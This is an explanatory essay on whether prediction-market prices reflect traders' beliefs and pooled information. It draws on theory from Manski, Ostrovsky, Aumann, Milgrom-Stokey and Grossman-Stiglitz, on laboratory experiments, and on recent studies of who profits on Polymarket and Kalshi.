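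The derivation assumes that no trader can move the price alone or has any other stake in the event. A farmer who buys a drought contract as insurance pushes its price up even if he doesn't think a drought is especially likely. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that weighting by wealth could make a price more accurate than a plain average if people with a record of good judgment have grown richer. It could also make the price less accurate, since people get rich for many reasons unrelated to forecasting.

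### Bold bettors and Manski's bounds

The economist Charles Manski started the argument by asking what justifies reading a price as a probability. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2006) modeled traders who care only about their average gain. Each has a fixed budget and puts all of it on whichever side looks underpriced, even if only slightly.

At a price of 60 cents, a dollar bet on the event buys 1/0.60, or about 1.67 contracts, and a dollar bet against it buys 1/0.40, or 2.5. The total number of contracts on each side has to match, which happens only if 60% of the money is on the event. If everyone has the same budget, then 60% of the traders think the chance is above 60%, and 40% think it is below. The price does not show how far above or below their estimates are.

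Many crowds fit that description. In the most pessimistic one, 40% of the traders think the event is impossible and the other 60% put its chance just above 60%, so the mean belief is about 0.60 × 0.60 = 36%. In the most optimistic one, 60% are certain of the event and the rest put its chance just below 60%, so the mean belief is about 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 84%. In general, if the price is p, the mean belief can be anywhere between p² and 2p − p².

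| Price | Lowest mean belief | Highest mean belief |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 30 cents | 9% | 51% |
| 50 cents | 25% | 75% |
| 60 cents | 36% | 84% |
| 95 cents | 90.25% | 99.75% |

The range always has the price at its centre, and it is narrow only when the price is close to zero or a dollar.

Under these rules, the price instead stays at the sceptic's 30 cents. The enthusiast spends all of her $100, but the sceptic has enough money to take the other side of every bet, so the enthusiast's opinion doesn't affect the price.

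Manski also found that the price can stay the same while opinions change. If every trader's belief moves halfway toward the price after they see it, each belief is still on the same side of the price, so each trader places the same bet. Manski noted that Mukhtar Ali had derived the same equation for two-horse races in 1977. Ali offered it as an explanation for why favourites at racetracks win more often than the odds imply and longshots win less often.

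### How far the price strays from the average

Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied that Manski's case was "a worst-case scenario", because few people stake everything on a one-cent difference between the price and their belief. They calculated prices for traders with various degrees of caution. When beliefs were spread evenly over ten percentage points, the price was usually within one point of the mean belief. The gap grew with disagreement and was largest near zero and a dollar. Traders less cautious than those with logarithmic utility pulled the price toward 50 cents. More cautious traders pushed it toward the extremes, because they bet heavily only when their beliefs were far from the price.

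On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents on the Tradesports exchange, and polls showed that about 62% of the public thought Bush the likelier winner. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated the mean belief that would fit both numbers and got between 54% and 59% for every style of betting they tried, including Manski's. This was an easy test, since prices near 50 cents tend to be close to the mean belief anyway, and it assumed that the traders' beliefs resembled the public's.

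More direct evidence comes from a free online contest in which, over four seasons, about 1,300 players per game estimated American football teams' chances of winning. Market prices for the same games were usually close to the players' average estimate. Opinions about the stock market varied much more. In a survey of American consumers, the average estimate of the chance that a share fund would gain at least 10% in a year was 31%, with a standard deviation of 25 points. When people disagree that much, the price depends heavily on how much risk they will take.

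The dispute therefore depends mostly on how people bet and how much they disagree. Manski's bounds are correct for the traders he described, but the extreme cases require a crowd split into two camps. Such a split is unusual for football but may be less so for politics. Wolfers and Zitzewitz accept that their reassurance can fail when beliefs fall into two distant clusters. The time until settlement also affects prices. Someone who buys at 20 cents ties up 20 cents until then, while someone who bets the other way ties up 80. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) describes how this difference pulls prices toward 50 cents when the event is years away and the money could earn a return elsewhere.

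*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, replies more bluntly. It grants that a price isn't the traders' mean belief but questions whether anyone said it was. Supporters of these markets claim that prices predict events well, and Manski had not proposed a better way to combine what people know. This is a fair answer about forecasting, but it gives up the idea that a price measures opinion and doesn't explain why a number that depends on traders' budgets and willingness to take risks should predict anything.

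### From averaging beliefs to pooling evidence

One possible explanation is that traders learn from the price. In the cases so far, their beliefs have been fixed or have moved only a little. Suppose two people each start at 50%, and separate evidence moves each of them to 70%. Their pooled information supports 84%, but a market can reach that figure only if at least one of them infers something from what the other is doing.

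The process is easiest to follow in Robin Hanson's market scoring rule, which companies such as Ford and General Electric have used internally. A trader replaces the current public forecast with a new one, without waiting for someone to take the other side of a bet. Once the outcome is known, the trader receives the improvement in the forecast's score, or pays the difference if the score got worse. The score can be based on the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

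Suppose the forecast starts at 50% and Ann, whose evidence supports 70%, changes it to 70%. If the event happens, the squared gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.09 and she gains 16 cents on a $1 scale. If it doesn't, the gap grows from 0.25 to 0.49 and she loses 24 cents. Her average gain is

0.70 × $0.16 − 0.30 × $0.24 = $0.04.

If she had exaggerated and said 80%, her average gain would have fallen to 3 cents. When she has only one chance to trade, she does best by stating what she really believes.

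Ben has seen Ann move the forecast from 50% to 70%. He infers how strong her evidence was, combines it with his own equally strong evidence, and raises the forecast to 84%. Ann can infer from his move that he had favourable evidence too. If his evidence had been equally strong but unfavourable, he would have moved the forecast back to 50%.

Traders in this market give their forecasts as numbers, which also helps protect it from the kind of cascade in which a thousand people end up following two. The people in that cascade could say only "true" or "false". If they had traded in turn on the same evidence, the first two could have moved the forecast to 60% and then 69%. A third person with contrary evidence would have moved it back to 60%, and the fourth would have taken that change into account.

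This depends on Ben knowing what sort of evidence Ann might have. If he suspects that she read the same article he did, he should leave the forecast at 70%. *Collective Intelligence in Science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) shows how much such guesses can matter. Suppose an illness is equally likely at first to come from a virus, a toxin or a gene. One expert has ruled out the toxin, and another has ruled out the gene. Each puts the chance of a virus at 50%, but if they compared notes they would be certain it was a virus.

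If they exchange only their probabilities, each can work out that the other has ruled out something that had a one-third chance of being true, but not what it was. If they assume they ruled out different things, both move to 100%. If they assume they ruled out the same thing, both stay at 50%. If they consider every degree of overlap equally likely, they settle on about 69%. They have the same evidence in all three cases, so the results differ only because of their assumptions about each other.

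### Two coins and a price that never moves

Traders can fail to learn from each other even when they understand each other's situation perfectly. Suppose that Ann and Ben each see the result of a different fair coin, and that a contract pays $1 if the two coins match. Together, they have enough information to know for certain whether the contract will pay. But whether Ann sees heads or tails, there is a 50% chance that Ben's coin matches hers, so she values the contract at 50 cents. Ben values it at 50 cents for the same reason. Neither can learn anything from the other's quotes, so the price stays at 50 cents however long they trade.

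A biased coin solves the problem. Suppose Ben's coin lands heads 60% of the time. Ann now puts the chance of a match at 60% if her own coin shows heads and at 40% if it shows tails, so her quote reveals her coin. Ben then knows both results and moves the price to $1 if the coins match or to zero if they don't. If Ben had quoted first, his quote would have revealed nothing, because Ann's coin is fair and he expects a match half the time whatever his own coin shows.

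The price gets stuck at 50 cents only when both coins are exactly fair, but nearly fair coins could be just as bad in practice. If Ben's coin landed heads 50.1% of the time, Ann would quote either 50.1 or 49.9 cents, and the two quotes would look the same on an exchange that trades in whole cents.

*Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan, 2012) gives a political version. An analyst in Washington knows whether a candidate needs to win or lose the Iowa caucus, an early state contest, to become president. A voter in Iowa knows who will win the caucus but not how that will affect the presidency. If all the possibilities are equally likely, both value a contract on the presidency at 50 cents. The exchange can solve this by opening a second contract on the caucus itself. The Iowan trades it, and the analyst sees its price move and learns whether to buy or sell the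 contract on the presidency. An exchange may therefore need to offer contracts that nobody cares about for their own sake. Chen and colleagues also show that an exchange that knows nothing about who has what information may need an impractically large number of contracts to be sure of learning the answer to even one question.

### Ostrovsky's theorem

Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, showed that the price of a "non-separable" contract can stop moving before it reflects all the traders' information. A contract is non-separable if traders could share some set of starting probabilities under which the payout is still uncertain but all of them would give the same estimate whatever they had privately seen. Otherwise, it is separable.

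The bet on matching coins is non-separable because, when both coins are fair, the traders all agree on its value while its payout remains in doubt. A contract that pays only if both coins land heads is separable. Anyone who sees tails values it at zero, and anyone who sees heads values it at more than zero as long as the other coin might also show heads. The traders therefore can't all agree on its value while the payout is in doubt.

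According to the theorem, the price of a separable contract converges, as trading continues, to the average payout given the traders' pooled information. This happens in every equilibrium, meaning every pattern of behaviour in which no trader could gain by changing only their own strategy. For a non-separable contract, the price does not converge to that average for some starting probabilities, in at least one equilibrium.

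The proof uses an imaginary onlooker who has no private information but sees every quote and knows the traders' strategies. Like an efficient price, the onlooker's probabilities have no predictable drift, and because they must stay between zero and one, they eventually settle. Suppose they settled while the payout was still uncertain. Because the contract is separable, there would be some chance that at least one trader's estimate differed from the price, and that trader could profit by moving it. The same opportunity would come up in every late round, so a trader who kept passing it up would not be maximising profit. The onlooker's uncertainty must therefore disappear, and the price must end at the right value.

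Theorists had found this easier to show for markets in which every trader is too small to affect the price. Ostrovsky's market can have as few as two traders, and they may bluff or hold back for a while. Laffont and Maskin (1990), in *The Efficient Market Hypothesis and Insider Trading on the Stock Market*, had argued that a trader big enough to move the price will often prefer to keep it the same whether the news is good or bad. Ostrovsky answers that this conclusion comes from the details of their model. One difference is that their market opens for trade only once, while his traders can trade any number of times.

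He also makes demanding assumptions about traders, who must start from the same probabilities, be neutral about risk, know what kinds of information the others could have, and reason without error. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) relaxed one of these assumptions and found that even markets for separable contracts can fail to combine traders' information when some traders have only vague probabilities and dislike vagueness. The opening price, which an uninformed market maker sets, can then affect how much information trading reveals. They observed the same problems in an experiment.

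Separability is also hard to check because it depends on what information each trader has. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2026) shows that very few contracts are separable however information is distributed among traders. One kind pays one amount in a single state of the world and another amount in every other state. The other kind pays its highest amount in one state, its lowest in another, and a middle amount in all the rest. A contract on a presidential election is neither kind, because a candidate can win or lose in many ways. When research costs little, more contracts are reliable, but the bet on matching coins is still not one of them. An ordinary yes-or-no contract is therefore not guaranteed to combine traders' information, though the biased coin example suggests that it may still work well from most starting points.

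### Clues, certificates and a bingo cage

In a laboratory, researchers can hand out the information themselves and see how much of it the price reflects. Plott and Sunder ran the best-known experiments of this kind, with students in the United States and India, and reported them in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (1988). Eight or twelve students traded certificates by calling out bids and offers. At the end of each period, a certificate paid a dividend, exchangeable for real money, that depended on whether the state was X, Y or Z. If the state was X, the researchers told half the students that it was not Y and the other half that it was not Z. No student knew the state, but any two with different clues could have worked it out together.

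*Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2019) uses a market at the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad to explain how a price could reveal what a certificate is worth. The certificate was worth 50, 240 or 490 francs with equal probability. When the value is 50, students who know that it isn't 240 estimate it at 270, the average of 50 and 490. Those who know that it isn't 490 estimate 145. If they ignored one another, bidding would push the price up to 270. But a student who had been told "not 50" would value the certificate at 365 and would willingly pay 300. When nobody bids that much, an attentive trader can conclude that nobody received that clue, so the value must be 50.

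The students took a while to reach that point. The average prices come from the working-paper version of Plott and Sunder:

| True value | Estimates from the two clues | Average price, first time | Average price, last time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 francs | 145 and 270 | 222 | 84 |
| 240 francs | 145 and 365 | 235 | 240 |
| 490 francs | 270 and 365 | 291 | 449 |

Without any clues, a certificate would be worth 260 francs on average. How far the price moved from 260 toward the true value roughly measures how much of the private information it reflected. When the true value was 50 or 490, the price moved less than a fifth of the way the first time and more than four-fifths the last time. The final prices of 84 and 449 were also outside the range of estimates that the clues supported, so the students can't have merely averaged their separate opinions. Another market, at the California Institute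 of Technology, did even better, with final averages of 50, 240 and 489 francs.

Those certificates paid everyone the same dividend. When different students received different dividends for the same certificate, the market mostly failed to pool their information, and in one such market the price stayed about the same whatever the state was. A student who saw a high bid couldn't tell whether the bidder had good news or simply earned more from the certificate. Plott and Sunder then kept the unequal dividends but let the students trade a separate certificate for each state. Prices for the states that hadn't occurred fell close to zero, and the price for the true state approached its correct value.

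A prediction-market contract pays everyone the same dollar, so it is closer to the successful designs. Traders who buy for insurance or out of loyalty to a candidate bring back some of the confusion, because other people may think their trades reflect information.

### A replication that mostly failed

The encouraging results came from only five markets. In all five, the pooled value predicted final prices better than a model in which traders use only their own clues. If the two models were equally good, that would happen by chance about one time in 32.

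Corgnet and colleagues repeated the five markets with 144 students at Chapman University in California. They ran each market four times, kept the spoken auctions, and registered their plan in advance. They did not find the same strong evidence of pooling. In a revised version, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, they say that the replication "largely fails" and give a very low probability that pooled information describes these markets better than the traders' separate clues do. They then tried a new market that combined features of the original designs, in which pooling was robust. They conclude that pooling is fragile and that we should expect it only in limited circumstances.

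Corgnet and colleagues list several other experiments in which computerised versions of the single-certificate market produced substantial mispricing. In 2018 Lionel Page and Christoph Siemroth tested markets with a separate contract for each state, in a harder setting where even the pooled clues left the answer uncertain. These markets also failed to combine the clues. Experiments in which traders had to pay for their information, including others by Page and Siemroth and by Corgnet's group, gave similar results. Galanis and Mikhalishchev summarise these experiments as showing that traders tend to buy too much information, and that prices become more accurate as traders buy more but still don't reflect all of it.

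Osipov and Osipov describe an experiment in which participants traded on the order in which three genes activate one another. When each person's clues were private and others could learn about them only through prices, the market failed to pool the information in half of the cases. When the experimenters made all the clues public, either at once or gradually, the final price matched the correct probability every time. The traders could weigh evidence they had, but often couldn't infer other people's evidence from prices.

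This resembles the difference between the semi-strong and strong forms of Fama's theory, and it removes one advantage markets seem to have over ordinary opinion. People who disagree in conversation can give their reasons, so nobody has to infer them from a price. Osipov and Osipov propose adding a chat to a play-money market, so that a trader with unusual evidence can buy first, explain why, and profit when the others are persuaded.

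## Who corrects a wrong price, and what pays them

If the contract on the bill is worth 70 cents and trades at 60, a well-informed buyer gains 10 cents on average, and the seller loses the same amount. The third premise of the argument, that people who know better gain by correcting the public figure, therefore depends on other people continuing to take the losing side. Two theorems suggest that rational people would refuse to do so.

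### Agreeing to disagree

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, considered two people who start from the same probabilities and then see different evidence. He proved that if their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the estimates, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

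To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's estimate is 70%, and consider every situation that this common knowledge leaves open. Ann would see different evidence in different situations, but all of it would lead her to 70%, so the chance of the event across all of them must also be 70%. If Ben's estimate were commonly known to be 60%, the same reasoning would make that chance 60%, which contradicts the first result.

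Aumann illustrated the theorem with a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely at first. Ann tosses it once and gets heads, so she puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. Ben tosses it once, gets tails, and says 1/3. When they exchange estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Now suppose each tosses the coin four times without knowing how many tosses the other had. Ann gets three heads and Ben gets one. Their estimates are again 2/3 and 1/3, but Ann can't tell whether Ben's figure comes from one toss or several, and she may reasonably give more weight to her own evidence. If they keep exchanging revised estimates, they will eventually agree. Aumann's second example shows that a single number can leave out how much evidence is behind it. This qualifies the view of the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, who call another person's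 opinion a powerful summary of everything that person knows, in a passage reproduced by Econlib (2015).

People who respect each other do disagree. Aumann thought this might be because they start from different probabilities or suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

### A bet that both sides should refuse

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, asked what a grain trader should do after receiving a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season. They concluded that the trader can't profit from the report if three conditions hold. First, everyone's holdings already suit them, so nobody needs to trade for insurance or cash. Second, everyone agrees on how to interpret evidence. Third, when a trade takes place, it is common knowledge that all parties find it acceptable. Under these conditions, people would trade only if they hoped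 to make a favourable bet, and another person's willingness to take the other side suggests that the bet is unfavourable.

We can retell their main example as a bet on a harvest. Ben pays Ann $1 if the harvest is good, and Ann pays Ben $1 if it is bad. The chance of a good harvest depends on a soil reading from 1 to 5, which neither of them sees exactly.

| Reading | Chance of this reading | Chance of a good harvest | What Ann knows | What Ben knows |
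|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the reading is 3. Ann knows it is 3 or 4, so she puts the chance of a good harvest at 2/3. Ben knows it is 2 or 3, so he puts the chance of a bad harvest at 2/3. If they think no further, both accept the bet.

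Now suppose Ann and Ben consider each other's reasoning. Ben would refuse if he knew the reading was 1, because the harvest would probably be good. So if Ann knows "1 or 2" and Ben accepts, the reading must be 2, and she has only a 25% chance of winning. She should therefore refuse whenever she knows "1 or 2". Ben can work this out, so when he knows "2 or 3" and Ann accepts, he knows the reading is 3 and the bet is even. Ann reaches the same conclusion by starting from the other end of the table. Neither now expects to gain from the bet, so even a slight dislike of risk is enough to stop it.

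The economist Milton Harris called this result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

Prices can still change in such a world without a single trade, because everyone revises what they would pay. Milgrom and Stokey admitted that this leaves a puzzle about how information gets into the price if informed traders don't act on it. *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021), a post on the blog Uneasy Money, objects that their theory avoids the puzzle by assuming that every trader can already calculate the right price. The objection is fair, because the theorem describes where prices could settle but not how they get there.

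People trade constantly in real markets, so at least one of the conditions must fail. Farmers buy insurance, people read the same evidence differently, and some people enjoy betting.

A sponsor can also pay, as whoever ran the scoring-rule market did when Ann earned 4 cents on average for moving the forecast to 70%. The payments add up to the total improvement in the forecast since the market opened. If the forecast opens at 50%, the squared gap between forecast and outcome can fall by at most 0.25, so the sponsor can lose no more than 25 cents on a $1 scale, however many people trade. *Elite-Only Financial Markets*, a post on Overcoming Bias, describes a four-year tournament in which 1,300 people forecast 147 questions. Those who used a logarithmic version of the scoring rule did better than those who had to trade with one another in an ordinary auction.

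### What it costs to know better

Information usually costs something to collect. Suppose it takes $500 of work to discover that the contract on the bill is worth 70 cents. At a price of 60 cents, the researcher has to buy 5,000 contracts to break even. If the first purchase revealed the discovery, the price would jump to 70 cents and the researcher would lose the $500. Anyone who foresaw this would not do the research. But if nobody does it, the price reflects none of the information it would have uncovered, and research becomes profitable again.

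*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models this problem with a risky asset that pays θ + ε. Anyone can pay c to learn θ, while ε is pure chance. A share λ of the traders pay. The rest see only the price, but they know from experience how prices relate to payoffs.

The amount of the asset for sale also varies at random, and the uninformed traders can't observe it. When the price rises, they can't tell whether the informed traders have good news or the asset has become scarce. They can therefore infer only θ plus some noise from the price, and the noise gets smaller as more traders become informed.

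Traders switch between paying for research and relying on the price until neither is better than the other. With normally distributed payoffs and a standard formula for risk aversion, this happens when

Var(payoff given the price) / Var(payoff given θ) = e^(2ac),

where a measures how much traders dislike risk. The left side compares the uncertainty of someone who relies on the price with that of someone who paid for research. If ac is 0.05, the ratio is about 1.105, so the person who relies on the price faces a variance about 10.5% larger. A smaller difference wouldn't justify the cost of research. If θ and ε contribute equally to the asset's ups and downs, the price then reflects about 89% of the variation in θ. If research costs twice as much, the figure falls to about 78%.

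Noise in this model makes the price harder to interpret, which makes research more valuable, so more traders pay for it. The extra research exactly offsets the extra noise, provided that some traders are still uninformed. If the typical size of the random changes in supply doubles, the share of informed traders also doubles, and the price stays as informative as before. Grossman and Stiglitz could prove this only for their particular formulas, so the exact offset may not hold in other models. Without noise, the model has no equilibrium, for the same reason that nobody could profit from the $500 of research.

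In a prediction market, noise traders do what the random supply does in the model. They may bet for fun, out of loyalty to a candidate, or for insurance. If they sell the researcher 5,000 contracts at 60 cents each when the contracts are worth 70, they lose $500 on average, which pays for the research. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* notes that noise traders can push prices away from their proper values, so a small market might do better without them, but that informed trading would then pay less and people would collect less information.

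A price can't fully reflect information that is costly to collect. At best, its remaining errors are too small to repay the cost of finding them.

### When everyone follows the consensus

Common opinion has a similar problem with free riders, and it lacks the market's solution. Someone who spends a month checking whether a popular remedy works does all the work, while everyone who hears the result benefits. In a market, the researcher can buy before the news spreads and profit from other people's mistakes, but someone who checks a remedy makes no money from those who wrongly believe in it. If everyone adopted the majority's view, nobody would have much reason to look for new evidence, and that view would stop changing.

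Deference also has different effects in markets and polls. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, studied traders who defer partly to the price and so bet only a fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends. The price is then an average of beliefs weighted by wealth and confidence.

In the market where a sceptic with $900 says 30% and an enthusiast with $100 says 90%, the price is 36 cents. If the sceptic becomes unsure and bets half as much, the price rises to about 41 cents. If the sceptic defers completely and stops trading, it rises to the enthusiast's 90 cents. Traders who defer completely therefore lose their influence on the price to those who refuse to defer, even if the ones who refuse know nothing.

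A poll still counts the people who defer. If 10 people investigate a question and 90 copy them, the poll reports 100 opinions.

The temptation to defer to the consensus is strong. In ProbabilitySports, an online forecasting contest mentioned by Beygelzimer and colleagues, a plain average of the forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants. But the average could not have been calculated if every participant had waited to copy it.

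In 2007 Finney accepted that people would have to do things a little differently if everyone were a majoritarian. He suggested they might publish what they would believe if they weren't following the crowd. In *Naming beliefs*, Finney (2008) credited Rolf Nelson with noticing that there is no good term for such beliefs, and argued that they were arguably more useful to know, both for majoritarians and for everyone else.

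His suggestion would prevent the cascade in which a thousand people follow two, because everyone would report what they concluded from their own evidence instead of repeating the verdict.

The suggestion works less well when some people have much more evidence than others. Suppose Ann tosses Aumann's coin once and gets heads, while Ben tosses it ten times and gets three heads. Their estimates are 67% and 33%, which average 50%. Together they have four heads in eleven tosses, which supports an estimate of 38%. To reach 38%, Ann and Ben would also have to report how much evidence they have.

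Outside a laboratory, people may not know what they would think without the crowd. Someone who has heard since childhood that smoking causes cancer can't easily say what they would believe if they hadn't. Finney's reports also don't reward anyone for investigating. They would preserve the evidence people already have, but someone who plans to act on the consensus anyway has little reason to spend a weekend reading medical studies so that others can include their opinion in an average.

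### Money moves toward better forecasters

Markets can also learn from experience, because correct bets make people richer and the price gives more weight to richer traders. Beygelzimer and colleagues worked out how this happens when everyone follows the Kelly rule. A trader with wealth w and belief q who trades at price p ends up with

w × q/p if the event happens, and w × (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it doesn't.

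At a price of 36 cents, a "yes" outcome leaves the sceptic with 900 × 0.30/0.36 = $750 and the enthusiast with 100 × 0.90/0.36 = $250. If a similar question comes up next and neither has changed their mind, the price is

(750 × 0.30 + 250 × 0.90) / 1,000 = 0.45,

or 45 cents. After a "no", the sceptic would have had about $984 and the enthusiast about $16, and the next price would have been about 31 cents.

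Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, would produce the same changes. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that the sceptic has the right probability for such questions and 10% sure that the enthusiast does. After one "yes", the observer should be 75% sure of the sceptic and 25% sure of the enthusiast, which matches the pair's new shares of the money. The market as a whole updates correctly even though neither of its two members changes their mind.

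Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 such traders with equal wealth and randomly chosen beliefs. After an event had happened in 10 of 15 trials, the richest traders were those who put its chance near two-thirds. The researchers also scored each forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. They proved that, for any sequence of outcomes, the market's total score exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1/s), where s is that trader's initial share of the money. If the best trader starts with a tenth of the money, the gap is at most about 2.3 points in total, even after thousands of questions.

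The guarantee is relative to the market's best single member, who may be a poor forecaster. Suppose the sceptic and the enthusiast start with $500 each, and that events of this kind happen 60% of the time. The first price is 60 cents, which is exactly right because their errors cancel. But each "yes" triples the enthusiast's wealth relative to the sceptic's, and each "no" divides it by seven. Over ten typical questions, with six "yes" and four "no" outcomes, the enthusiast's relative wealth falls by about 70%. Eventually the sceptic owns nearly everything, so their errors no longer cancel and the price settles near 30 cents.

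How much people stake also affects how much money they accumulate. Someone who is right nine times out of ten but stakes everything each time goes broke at the first mistake. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that a Kelly bettor may accumulate money despite having a worse forecasting record than people who bet in other ways.

The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley found that markets select for accurate beliefs if traders are equally patient and markets are complete, meaning that people can trade on every possible eventuality. If some contracts don't exist, or if the better forecaster saves less, a trader with worse beliefs can end up with the money. Selection also needs many similar questions, and a presidential election comes only every four years. Between elections, losing traders can replace their losses from their wages.

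Polls have no comparable process. Someone who has been wrong ten times in a row still counts as one person in the next poll.

### Who makes money on Polymarket

Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so researchers can follow every account and see whether an informed minority profits at everyone else's expense. Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Jensen and Howard Kung did this in *Prediction Market Accuracy*, an April 2026 working paper covering 1.72 million accounts and about $13.8 billion of trading between 2023 and 2025.

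Profit alone is a poor sign of skill, since some people win a great deal by luck. Researchers therefore compared accounts' actual trades with simulations in which chance determined each trade's direction. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports that 3.14% of accounts formed the "informed minority" behind most of the price discovery, the process by which new information moves prices. According to LeCompte, in *Wisdom of a Few?*, these skilled traders and the market makers, another 0.1% of accounts, together took more than 30% of the profits.

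The Jerusalem Post reports that, in a further check, 44% of the accounts that looked skilled in one sample looked skilled again in another, compared with about 3% expected by chance. In a parallel test of mutual funds, about 10% stayed skilled. Among the accounts with the largest profits, only 12% did better than the simulations, and about 60% of the apparently lucky winners lost money on a separate set of events.

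Gómez-Cram explains in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that the trades of a minority of traders predict both later prices and final outcomes. The majority generate most of the trading volume but don't make prices more accurate, and their losses fund the minority's profits. This is largely what Grossman and Stiglitz's model predicts.

*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) examines 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion. Among users who made money, the top 1% took 76.5% of the profits. Finance Magnates' *Being Right About Dota 2 Paid Less Than Trading the Odds* reports that the study covered 2.4 million users and that 69% of accounts lost money.

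Akey and colleagues found that successful traders tend to use limit orders, which offer a stated price and wait for someone to accept it. Unsuccessful traders tend to use market orders, which take the best price available. Suppose a contract is worth 60 cents, and a patient trader offers to buy it at 59 and sell it at 61. Each time one impatient person sells and another buys, the patient trader makes 2 cents. The patient trader needs a good estimate of what the contract is worth, but not a better forecast than everyone else's.

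Whoever posts an offer risks trading with someone who knows more. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, used 41.6 million trades on Kalshi to see how market makers, who continually post such offers, survive this risk. He found that people bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly end in "no", and that their losses make up for what market makers lose to informed traders. For example, a market maker who sells 1,000 "yes" contracts at 12 cents on events with a 10% chance gains $20 on average. If an insider then buys 20 contracts at 12 cents on an event that is certain to happen, the market maker loses $17.60 and is still $2.40 ahead. Whelan (2025), in *Makers and Takers*, found a related pattern in more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts, where cheap contracts won far less often than their buyers needed to break even.

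The noise traders may therefore never trade directly with the informed traders. They can lose money to a market maker, who loses some of it to the informed traders.

### Kalshi's traders in the 2024 election

Before the 2024 presidential election, prediction markets gave Trump a higher chance of winning than the main poll-based models did. Critics suspected that the prices reflected the politics of the young men who use such markets. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, tested this with anonymised records, supplied by Kalshi, of election trading on its market from 4 October to 5 November 2024.

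The critics were right about who was trading. About 86% of the traders were male, and half were under 30. But Kalshi's prices were more accurate than the three models in the last month of the presidential race. Kalshi's Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) was 0.185, while the models scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

Crane and Strumpf's explanation is that most traders hardly affect the price:

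| Trades per person | Share of users | Share of volume | Return per dollar traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

People who traded once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. Among people who made ten or fewer trades, those who lived in more Republican areas bet more on Republicans. People who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and among them this difference disappeared when Crane and Strumpf weighted traders by the money they traded.

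They take this as the first direct confirmation in a major election market of the marginal-trader hypothesis, which holds that a few active and unbiased traders set the price. Robert Forsythe and colleagues proposed it in 1992 to explain why prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, were accurate even though the average trader showed familiar biases.

The exchange PredictIt limited each trader to $850 per contract. In its 2016 presidential market, registered Republicans placed 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats placed 36%. PredictIt's Brier score for the 2024 presidential race was 0.219, better than the models' but worse than the other markets'. Both results fit the hypothesis, because a limit on bets keeps unbiased traders from outweighing everyone else. Kalshi's weak performance in 24 House races also fits. Only $236,000 was at stake in those races,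 and FiveThirtyEight's model scored better than Kalshi, 0.192 to 0.241. But the contracts traded for just six days, and Crane and Strumpf say the sample is too small to rule out a bad week.

The Kalshi data are good evidence that the traders' politics did not distort the price, but much weaker evidence that the heaviest traders knew more than anyone else. People with more than 5,000 trades bought presidential contracts at prices that implied they would win 51.8% of the time, and they won 50.8%. They paid roughly fair prices, but someone who merely copied Polymarket would have too. Kalshi's prices stayed close to those on other exchanges, and Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that they can't tell where the information first entered the market.

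Most of the heavy traders' volume came from people who held both sides of a contract, as market makers do. Among heavy traders who bet mainly on one side, a partisan gap of about five percentage points remained. These traders did well, but one election is not enough to tell whether they were skilled or lucky.

### Skill, luck and inside information

All three 2026 studies find that a small group accounts for most of the profits, the price discovery or the volume, but their explanations differ. Gómez-Cram and his co-authors regard the 44% repeat rate as evidence of skill. Akey and colleagues find only modest persistence from month to month and warn that it may come from sample selection. Crane and Strumpf raise a similar concern about the high returns of active traders. People who lose their first bet may quit, while winners have more money to keep trading, so a long trading record can be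 a result of success as well as a cause.

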